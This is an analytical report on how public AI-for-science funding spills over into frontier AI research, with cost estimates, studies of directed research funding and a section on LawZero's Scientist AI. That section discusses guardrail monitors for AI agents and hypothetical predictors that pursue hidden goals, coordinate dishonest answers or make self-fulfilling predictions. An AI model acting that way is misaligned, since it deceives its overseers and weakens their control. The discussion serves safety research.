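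Spending on AI for science could plausibly contribute to AI research in very different ways, from Evo 2's published architecture to a young chemist who might one day take a job at OpenAI. At Periodic, people have so far mostly moved the other way, from AI into science.

### Ability mostly flows from general AI into science

Most science agents are scaffolds around a model that a frontier developer has already trained. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) attributes these agents' recent improvement to stronger frontier models, better scaffolds and customisation. Customisation often means writing a laboratory's know-how into text files called skills, each with instructions for a particular job.

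A science funder usually pays for the scaffold and the skills. A skill file on keeping a delicate cell line alive is no use to a frontier developer. Scaffolds are more general, but Google DeepMind notes that early ones often didn't transfer well to other agents or to later models.

The November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good example of general AI's abilities carrying over into science. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and produce a number between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its output varies noticeably, at least one input must noticeably influence the output. An ordinary computer can then quickly predict the output in most cases by looking up the most influential inputs first. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this rules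 out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof. Its paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), credits a research system that PSI built, running a non-public Anthropic model. The system may have made a real difference to finding the proof, but Anthropic had trained the model before PSI used it, and the theorem doesn't help anyone train a better model.

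General coding agents are also improving scientists' software. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes scientists using them to modernise programs for genomics and other fields. Many of these programs began as code that a small academic team wrote for a single paper. In a separate test, agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

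Science has also contributed to general AI, though often over decades. Stanford HAI credits linguistics and computational language research with helping lay the groundwork for modern language models, which linguists now use in their research.

### What flows back to AI developers

Revenue is the most obvious thing AI companies gain from this spending. Google DeepMind urges governments to ensure that all scientists can use the best AI agents. It expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total, even as a given level of ability gets cheaper. Google sells such agents, so it would benefit if governments took this advice.

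The amount of money that reaches AI R&D through scientists' use of AI agents depends on how heavily they use them. If 10,000 publicly funded scientists each used $20 of agents a day for 250 days, they would spend $50 million a year. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 a day in October 2026 at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At that rate, the same 10,000 scientists would spend $6 billion a year. If running the models cost 40% of the price and developers put half of the rest into R&D, AI R&D would receive $15 million in the first case and $1.8 billion in the second. No science budget is close to paying for such heavy use, but developers' revenue from scientists could become the largest channel if budgets for agents keep growing.

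Developers can also learn from how scientists use their models, if their agreements allow it. A long proof attempt is good training material if a computer can check the result, because the developer then knows for certain whether the attempt worked.

Test sets and training tasks can stay useful for years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that developers buy a training environment once and reuse it for later models. They also use records of earlier runs in later training. A public program that pays for one good set of tasks could therefore contribute to several generations of models.

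But developers can get science benchmarks from many other sources. Universities helped create all 11 of the 2025 benchmarks that Stanford HAI lists in physics, chemistry, astronomy and materials, and OpenAI has built its own science benchmark, FrontierScience.

### What developers' own agents can already do

Frontier developers need less outside help if their own agents are improving quickly at AI research. OpenAI has published two reports on this. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), says that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

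The second, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes reports its main results. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

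These figures don't isolate improvements in the models, because researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed that were behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key training insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

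The Rundown AI reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have lately been improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to on clearly defined benchmark tasks (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change, but this wasn't a controlled experiment.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups had AI, so the result measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much AI helps overall.

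Coding is only part of research, and a good programmer can still waste months on bad experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose AI experiments and learn from the results. The tested model described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. The study used eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on one H100 GPU. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt.

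They then compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Recent models seem to reach expert-level results much sooner, but they don't seem to improve much faster beyond that level.

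The tasks also favour models in some ways, because they give quick, clear scores and need only one GPU. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, but the drop could be chance because there were so few tasks.

None of this progress seems to have depended on science grants. Frontier developers have the models, the computing power, and thousands of real AI research problems to try their agents on. Jaffe and Sherburn think developers may not yet be training directly for this kind of judgement, so some of the improvement may be a by-product of making models better generally.

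TasteVal also gives some idea of how much an outside scaffold could add. One version made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, which raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped at all. At the current trend, new models would bring the estimated gain in about 1.4 months, so a charity that spent a year building something similar might find that newer models had overtaken it before release.

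### Is research a single skill?

Training a model on chemistry tasks could still make it better at AI research. If so, the science tasks that public programs create would be more valuable to frontier developers than they seem.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on science tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary mathematics and code, then compare how well they do AI research. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. FutureHouse's ether0 became narrower as it learned chemistry, but it was a small model trained on a limited set of problems.

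The startup Inherent has trained a 27-billion-parameter agent to choose and design experiments. According to an AI-written summary on SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), the agent beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating scientific papers. If that is right, developers can teach research judgement even to a fairly small model. The result doesn't show that judgement learned in one science carries over to another.

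There are reasonable arguments for and against the idea that skills learned in one science carry over to other fields. Much of science relies on general skills such as reading, planning, writing code and noticing mistakes, so a model that practises these in biology should improve at them elsewhere. But researchers develop much of their judgement by seeing many experiments in their own field succeed and fail. A biologist who has spent years growing cells, for example, hasn't learned from that work which changes to a small language model will still work on a large one.

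Another approach is to check whether different abilities rise together. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this score closely tracks the compute multiplier, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability than it appears, because nearly everything about AI models has improved since 2023. Any two things that rise over the same period tend to be closely correlated, as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are.

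The number of index points needed to double the compute multiplier also fell, from 15.7 before December 2025 to 4.6 since then. Models' skill at AI experiments has therefore grown faster than the earlier trend would have predicted from their general ability. Either something more specific than general ability has also improved, or the index doesn't measure part of what changed.

Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in other measures of ability and found it in three. These mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

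Choosing a good question is one such ability. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. Fable 5's choices matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that, in political science, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

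Models rarely tried something new in TasteVal, though it doesn't test the choice of question. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that other models submitted, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the 40-hour tasks as to AI.

Whether a task involves designing a study or choosing a question may therefore matter more than which science it comes from. If so, automatically scored science tasks mostly train models in skills they are already learning quickly. Records of experienced scientists choosing between research questions, along with the eventual results, would be rarer and might help AI R&D more, but they would take years to collect.

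### A rough estimate

The size of the spillover can be estimated by multiplying four numbers:

Contribution to AI R&D = spending × share going to general agents × share of the result usable in AI R&D × share that would not have happened anyway

The first number is in dollars a year, and the others are fractions. No one has measured any of the fractions, so the table shows the calculation for a low and a high example.

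| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Public and charitable spending on AI for science, per year | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Share going to general agents | 5% | 30% |
| Share of the result usable in AI R&D | 10% | 50% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 10% | 50% |
| **Contribution to AI R&D, per year** | **$0.5 million** | **$375 million** |

The high spending figure matches the White House's loosely defined $5 billion for Genesis. The low share for general agents is closer to what the cases suggest. ModCon received about 9% of the Energy Department's first Genesis awards, and only part of its work is on agents. ARIA's £6 million for AI scientists equals about 4% of Britain's £137 million strategy. Much of the rest pays for data, specialised models and laboratories. For example, the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories,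 according to Google DeepMind.

The share usable in AI R&D would be low for an agent that is best at planning work for laboratory robots, and high for one that writes and tests code. The last share is the hardest to judge. ARIA's decision to cancel its machine-learning effort is a reason to estimate it low, but a test set full of rare expert knowledge might justify a high estimate.

The high example is 750 times the low one, partly because it uses generous values for all four numbers. A middle figure, the geometric mean of the two, is about $14 million a year.

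Frontier developers spend far more than this on agents alone. Suppose they employ 5,000 researchers, the same invented figure as in the discussion of Periodic's hiring, and that each uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, as the median OpenAI researcher did in October. Their agents would cost $12 million per working day at list prices, or $3 billion a year. The low estimate would then equal about 20 minutes of their agent use, the middle one a little over a day, and the high one about six weeks. The $3 billion is probably too low in one respect, because it applies the median to everyone and the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 a day. But agents cost the companies that make them less than list price.

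Developers also pay for chips, buildings and staff. Even the high estimate is less than 0.4% of the Institute for Progress's $100 billion figure for recent investment in data centres.

The formula leaves out crowding in, which is when public funding attracts private funding. If each public dollar for general agents attracted two private dollars that investors would otherwise have spent outside AI, and the private money had similar effects, the high estimate would triple to about $1.1 billion. The formula also leaves out any profit developers make from selling models to scientists, and the slowdown in AI progress when science projects hire AI researchers or use scarce chips.

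### When an idea is worth more than it cost

One could object that this method values research by its cost. An idea, dataset or standard that costs little to produce can change a whole field.

Suppose AI companies use $100 billion of computing a year, and a science project finds a method that saves them 1% of it. If they would otherwise have found the method three months later, the project has saved them $250 million, which is 500 times the low estimate for all AI-for-science spending. The saving would be the same whether the grant was $50 million or $50,000. A 1% chance of such a discovery each year would add $2.5 million to the expected yearly contribution, and a 25% chance would add about $63 million.

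Of the six cases, Evo 2's architecture came closest to being such an idea. Its faster training could have saved language-model developers a great deal, but so far it doesn't seem to have carried over to their models. One near miss isn't enough to estimate a probability, but it is a reason not to treat the chance as zero.

The objection is weaker for datasets. The Protein Data Bank and the Materials Project have been very valuable in their own fields but have done almost nothing to improve language models, because they contain information that AI developers don't need.

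Standards such as benchmarks can have a wide influence for little money, because developers tend to work on what they can measure. An Open Philanthropy grant of under $3 million helped pay for LAB-Bench, which two governments then used to test a frontier model. But a biology benchmark mostly encourages progress in biology. A public benchmark for AI research would be more likely to speed up AI R&D, especially if developers could train on its tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept TasteVal's tasks private, mainly to keep the test reliable.

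The strongest support comes from hardware, where the Energy Department's supercomputer orders helped AMD compete with Nvidia. If chips made up half of a $100 billion investment and this competition lowered their price by 1%, AI companies would save $500 million, nearly as much as the department paid for one of the supercomputers. The orders were only part of the reason AMD could compete, but the machines may have done more for AI than any science agent that public money has paid for since.

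## Whether the spending can be aimed at safety

A funder may want any spillover into AI R&D, even a small one, to help safety research more than it helps capabilities. That is possible only if research money goes roughly where the funder directs it. Economists have tested whether it does in two large American programs, neither of them about AI.

### How far research money strays

The US Energy Department gives small companies grants of $150,000 to $1 million. Each year it publishes about 60 topics describing inventions it wants, and companies apply under one of them. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured how many patents the grants led to, who filed them and how closely the patents matched the topics.

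Simply counting patents in the funded technologies would be misleading, because the department may pick technologies that were about to take off anyway. Myers and Lanahan avoided this problem by using differences in state policy. By 2017, 16 states added 25% to 100% to their companies' federal grants without a further competition. If the solar companies are in such a state and the laser companies aren't, solar research gets extra money for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Myers and Lanahan compared about 10,000 classes of technology that had received different amounts of this extra money. They used the wording of topics and patents to judge how close each class was to what the department had asked for.

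For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced three more. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that 37% of the extra patents closely matched the department's topic, 40% matched it moderately and 23% matched it weakly. An extra patent of any kind cost about $340,000 in grants, but a closely matching one cost $908,000, so a funder who values only close matches pays about 2.7 times as much per patent. One recipient, Subsurface Insights, began with money to monitor contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers.

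These percentages depend on where one draws the line between a close match and a moderate one. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, an earlier version of the study also found that companies in other states tended to cut back their own work on the technologies that the grants targeted. A grant for safety tools could likewise lead a company to spend less of its own money on them.

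Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied medical research. Each institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks its applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area with unusually many just above it gets extra money more or less by chance. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by companies, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.3.

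The same $10 million led to 1.4 extra patents for the disease that the institute was funding and 2.2 for other diseases. Azoulay and colleagues estimated these numbers separately, so they don't add up to 2.7. Basic research often helps fields other than the one it was funded for. If the National Cancer Institute pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, for example, the results may also help people who study ageing.

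AI research probably strays at least as much, since a better way to train agents has more uses than a study of frog embryos. Myers reports in the Energy Department study that following citations alone would miss about half of the spillover, so the five documented links in the six cases are probably an undercount.

The percentages themselves don't apply to AI. A diabetes patent that comes out of cancer funding is still in medicine, whereas AI R&D is a distant field from the battery research a grant might fund. Neither study measured how much spilled over into one particular distant field. AI developers also keep many advances secret instead of patenting them. And public money had more room to make a difference in medicine, where the NIH paid for 28% of American research in 2008, while public AI-for-science programs spend far less than 1% of what companies spend on AI.

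Changing a field's direction can also take a long time. Donald (2023) used American patent data to model clean and dirty technologies that build on each other's advances. In the model, a carbon price and a subsidy for clean innovation eventually produced much more clean technology, but in one case half of the shift took 121 years. AI changes much faster than transport or power generation, so that figure is a poor guide to how long a shift in AI would take. But AI safety and capabilities research are similarly interdependent, because safety researchers use the models and methods that capabilities researchers produce.

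### The case for aiming

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think funders can direct their spending well enough to make a difference. A funder might bring an AI application forward by only weeks or months if companies already want it, but could bring a neglected one forward by many months or even years. They don't expect anyone to gain decades. When AI is improving quickly, gains of this size may be enough to change which of two abilities arrives first.

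They list several things funders can pay for. One is data, including material researchers usually throw away, such as working notes and conversations. These could help train an AI to do research because they show the steps between an idea and a result. Funders can also pay for tests that score how well a task is done, for scaffolds, and for fixing whatever keeps people from using a finished tool, such as a poor interface. Computing time will matter more as AI does more of the research, because the fields that get it will advance fastest.

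A foundation could aim its spending at alignment without building a new language model. It could pay 30 researchers to record their failed experiments and explain what went wrong, commission a private test of whether an agent can spot a flawed alignment experiment, and rent GPUs that only alignment teams may use.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which its author describes as unfinished, proposes restrictions alongside funding. It identifies the ability to do AI R&D as the most worrying AI capability, since fully automating AI research could make progress extremely fast. Under the proposal, only an international project could train very large systems meant to automate machine-learning research or chip design. Companies could still train other large models, and governments would reward helpful ones, such as AI for forecasting or policy analysis,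 through grants, prizes and promises to buy access once they were built.

A reader of the note objected that it would be hard to define clearly which AI systems can do AI R&D. The note compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance, and adds that only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs. That is a reasonable answer for companies that deliberately evade the rule, but it helps less with an honest company whose chemistry agent turns out to be good at machine learning. The note also acknowledges that outsiders might modify a permitted model to do forbidden things.

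The two proposals also conflict over alignment research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want AI to automate it, but alignment experiments are mostly machine-learning programs. The note's rule would probably forbid a large model that could run them well.

### Two objections

A head start may not last, which is largely why ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning effort. Forethought accepts that market forces and better models will often outweigh a funder's work, but argues that even a temporary lead can be vital at a critical time and that funders can choose work that lasts longer. It recommends neglected applications, work that is slow to automate because it needs people or living organisms, and good datasets rather than scaffolds built for one model.

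The advice about datasets is convincing, but a dataset that lasts also helps capabilities researchers for longer. The argument about timing is harder to use because nobody knows when the critical time will be.

The other objection is that a tool that automates alignment research will also automate capabilities research. Forethought accepts this, but replies that a funder should weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the harm of having less time to prepare for advanced AI. It argues that the tool will probably be worth it in some circumstances, however much someone dislikes faster AI. That is likely true, but it doesn't help a funder tell which tools are worth it.

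A better reply is that a charity's agent adds little to what frontier developers already have, while an alignment team that lacks engineers or computing time could gain much more. This reply fails if the charity discovers something the developers don't have, such as a reliable way to teach an agent which experiments are worth running.

### A test for individual programs

To compare the two effects, a funder can divide the proportional gain to safety research by the proportional gain to AI R&D:

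Score = (gain to safety research / size of safety research) / (gain to AI R&D / size of AI R&D)

A score above one means the program speeds up safety research by a larger percentage than it speeds up AI R&D. Percentages are the right measure if the concern is which of the two finishes first.

Suppose a program produces a research agent worth $20 million a year to its users, and 90% of that value goes to AI R&D. The numbers in this example are invented.

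| | AI R&D | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending per year | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Value of the agent per year | $18 million | $2 million |
| Proportional gain | 0.036% | 0.4% |

The score is 0.4 / 0.036, or about 11. Capabilities researchers get nine times as much value from the agent, but safety research gains more in proportion because it is a hundredth of the size of capabilities research. With these totals, any program that sends more than about 1% of its benefit to safety scores above one. The middle figure from the formula in the previous section is that AI-for-science programs contribute $14 million a year to AI R&D. If that is right, they would need to contribute only $140,000 a year to safety research for a score of one.

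That makes the test easy to pass, perhaps too easy. The result depends heavily on what counts as safety research. If the total includes work on making commercial products follow instructions, it might be $5 billion instead of $500 million, and the same agent would score only 1.1. Dollars are also a poor measure of progress if a safety team lacks good ideas and the agent only speeds up coding.

An agent also does nothing for safety if alignment researchers could use it but don't. On the public evidence, ARIA's AI Scientists program has not yet produced any gain to safety.

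### Shorter deadlines

A program can score above one and still shorten the time between the arrival of alignment methods and the arrival of dangerous systems. In the earlier hypothetical example, the necessary alignment methods were six years away and dangerously capable systems eight, a margin of two years. If a program makes AI R&D 1% faster, the dangerous systems arrive about 29 days sooner. If it also makes alignment research 1.1% faster, the methods arrive about 24 days sooner. The program scores 1.1, but the margin shrinks by about five days because the same percentage speedup saves more days over a longer period.

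The program needs a score of about 1.3 (eight years divided by six) to preserve the margin in this example. The required score is higher if some of the preparation can't go faster. If three of the six years are for passing laws, training inspectors and watching how AI systems behave in ordinary use, research agents can shorten only the other three, and the required score is about 2.7. If the research is finished and only the laws remain, no score would preserve the margin.

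The agent that scored 11 would pass either version of this test. It would bring the dangerous systems forward by about a day and the alignment methods by four to nine days. But people who prepare in other ways, such as planning for pandemics or negotiating treaties, might lose a day of preparation and gain nothing. One day is a small loss, but they would lose almost nine months to a program that made AI R&D 10% faster, whatever its score.

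### Five levers

Funders have at least five ways to influence where the benefits go. They already use all five, though mostly for reasons other than AI safety.

| Lever | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | The UK government buys data on how drugs attach to proteins | The purchase does nothing for safety research either |
| Which topics are eligible | ARIA required AI scientists to do laboratory experiments | The winners can use their improved agents for anything |
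| Who gets access | The US Energy Department must vet outside users of the Genesis platform | Frontier developers are already partners |
| What recipients publish | ARIA keeps the details of its agent's test worlds secret | Secrecy shuts out scientists and safety researchers too |
| What partners give back | The Energy Department makes companies share costs and manufacture in the US | The terms bring no benefit to safety |

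Funders can limit spillover most dependably by choosing what they buy. The British drug data will do almost nothing for language models, regardless of who gets it or what the contract says. To help safety as well, a funder has to buy something that safety researchers need, such as computing time or a test of honesty, and those purchases are closer to AI R&D. Open Philanthropy's grant for biology benchmarks shows the risk, since FutureHouse used part of the resulting test to train agents.

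Rules about topics are weaker. The Energy Department's small-business topics are specific, yet well under half of the extra patents closely matched them. Topic rules can also exclude too much, as when ARIA's laboratory rule excluded most alignment research. A funder could write an exception for alignment experiments, but some applicants would then describe ordinary AI research as alignment.

Access rules work best when the people a funder wants to exclude are outsiders. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order requires "uniform and stringent" rules for data and strong vetting of external users, but leaves open who may use the platform. Security vetting could keep out a foreign spy, but it doesn't address an approved American company that wants to train a better model. Sokhansanj and Arnold also ask what happens when private scientists combine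 federal models or data with their own experiments, which federal rules may not cover. Reserving some of the computing for alignment teams would be easier to enforce than trying to stop approved users from learning about AI.

Secrecy is more suitable for test questions than for scientific results, which patients may be waiting for. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies benefit from public science mainly through what scientists publish, so a funder that kept its results secret would lose much of what it paid for. A more modest condition would be to require partners to keep records of how they train AI and report them to the funder. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists unsafe self-improvement among six problems that AI scientists raise, and calls for monitoring where training data comes from and when AI output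 goes back into training. Reporting this information wouldn't prevent spillover, but it would make estimates of spillover depend less on guesswork.

Funders have made the least use of requiring partners to give something back. None of the programs in the six cases appears to require a company to give safety researchers anything in exchange for public money or data. The Energy Department is in a good position to ask, because companies can't get its nuclear and accelerator data anywhere else. It could request access to models before release, computing time for alignment teams, or records of how agents failed on the platform. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project shows that at least one company will pay for safety research voluntarily. But a company might offer credits for a model that safety researchers don't need. A funder with nothing unique to offer also has little bargaining power,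 especially with a company as well funded as Periodic.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

A funder can pay for a different kind of research system instead of attaching conditions to someone else's agent. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, is building one called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict without having goals. Anthony Aguirre argues for narrow tools because they avoid combining intelligence, generality and autonomy. LawZero is trying to keep intelligence and generality but remove autonomy.

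LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two main design choices, the first of which is how Scientist AI learns from text. If a web page claims that a supplement cures colds, an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI is meant to record only that someone made the claim, and then look for the best explanation, such as that the supplement works or that the author is selling it. LawZero hopes this will let the system learn from what people write without adopting their goals and biases.

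The second choice in LawZero's training method is to reward the system for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens because of its answers. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. An AI that earned a reward whenever its predictions came true could learn to make predictions that cause the predicted event. For example, if someone asks an AI whether a bank will fail this month, and it says yes and the answer becomes public, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

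The predictor doesn't act by itself. Separate code that people can inspect carries out any web search or tool use the larger system needs, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky. LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold. With a threshold of 1%, for instance, it would stop an agent from deleting a company's records if it estimated a 3% chance of harm.

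LawZero launched with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in donations, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The donors included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's first engineers. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025, and Nvidia donated computing in July 2026. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). If the full sum arrives, governments will have given several times what the launch donors did, so this may be another case of philanthropy attracting much larger sums.

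The main result so far is a mathematical argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio's team published in mid-2026. It concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers. Training gives it no incentive to do so and penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would have to report.

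This argument is a good reason to build and test the system, but it doesn't show that the system works. LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to check them. The argument also covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not the risks from people who misuse the predictor, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of it.

There seems to be little published criticism of the paper yet, though it discusses objections itself. The limit on agents matters most in practice. A predictor becomes largely an agent once software repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Customers will want such agents, and LawZero is already researching how to extend its system to provide them. The argument would then cover only one component of a product whose risk could come from the whole system.

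LawZero also has to make the design competitive. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. A LawZero executive said the organisation might eventually build a full alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. The guardrail looks more realistic, because developers could adopt it without giving up their own models. But it would have to recognise harmful plans by agents that may be more capable than it is.

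Even a perfectly honest Scientist AI could speed up AI R&D. LawZero expects it to generate hypotheses and help researchers in medicine, climate science, cybersecurity and AI safety. A frontier developer could use the same system to predict which of 20 changes to a training method was most likely to work, and an accurate prediction could save weeks of computing. LawZero argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design. If so, making the system safer would also make it more useful for AI R&D, and LawZero's funders would still have to decide who may use it for that purpose.
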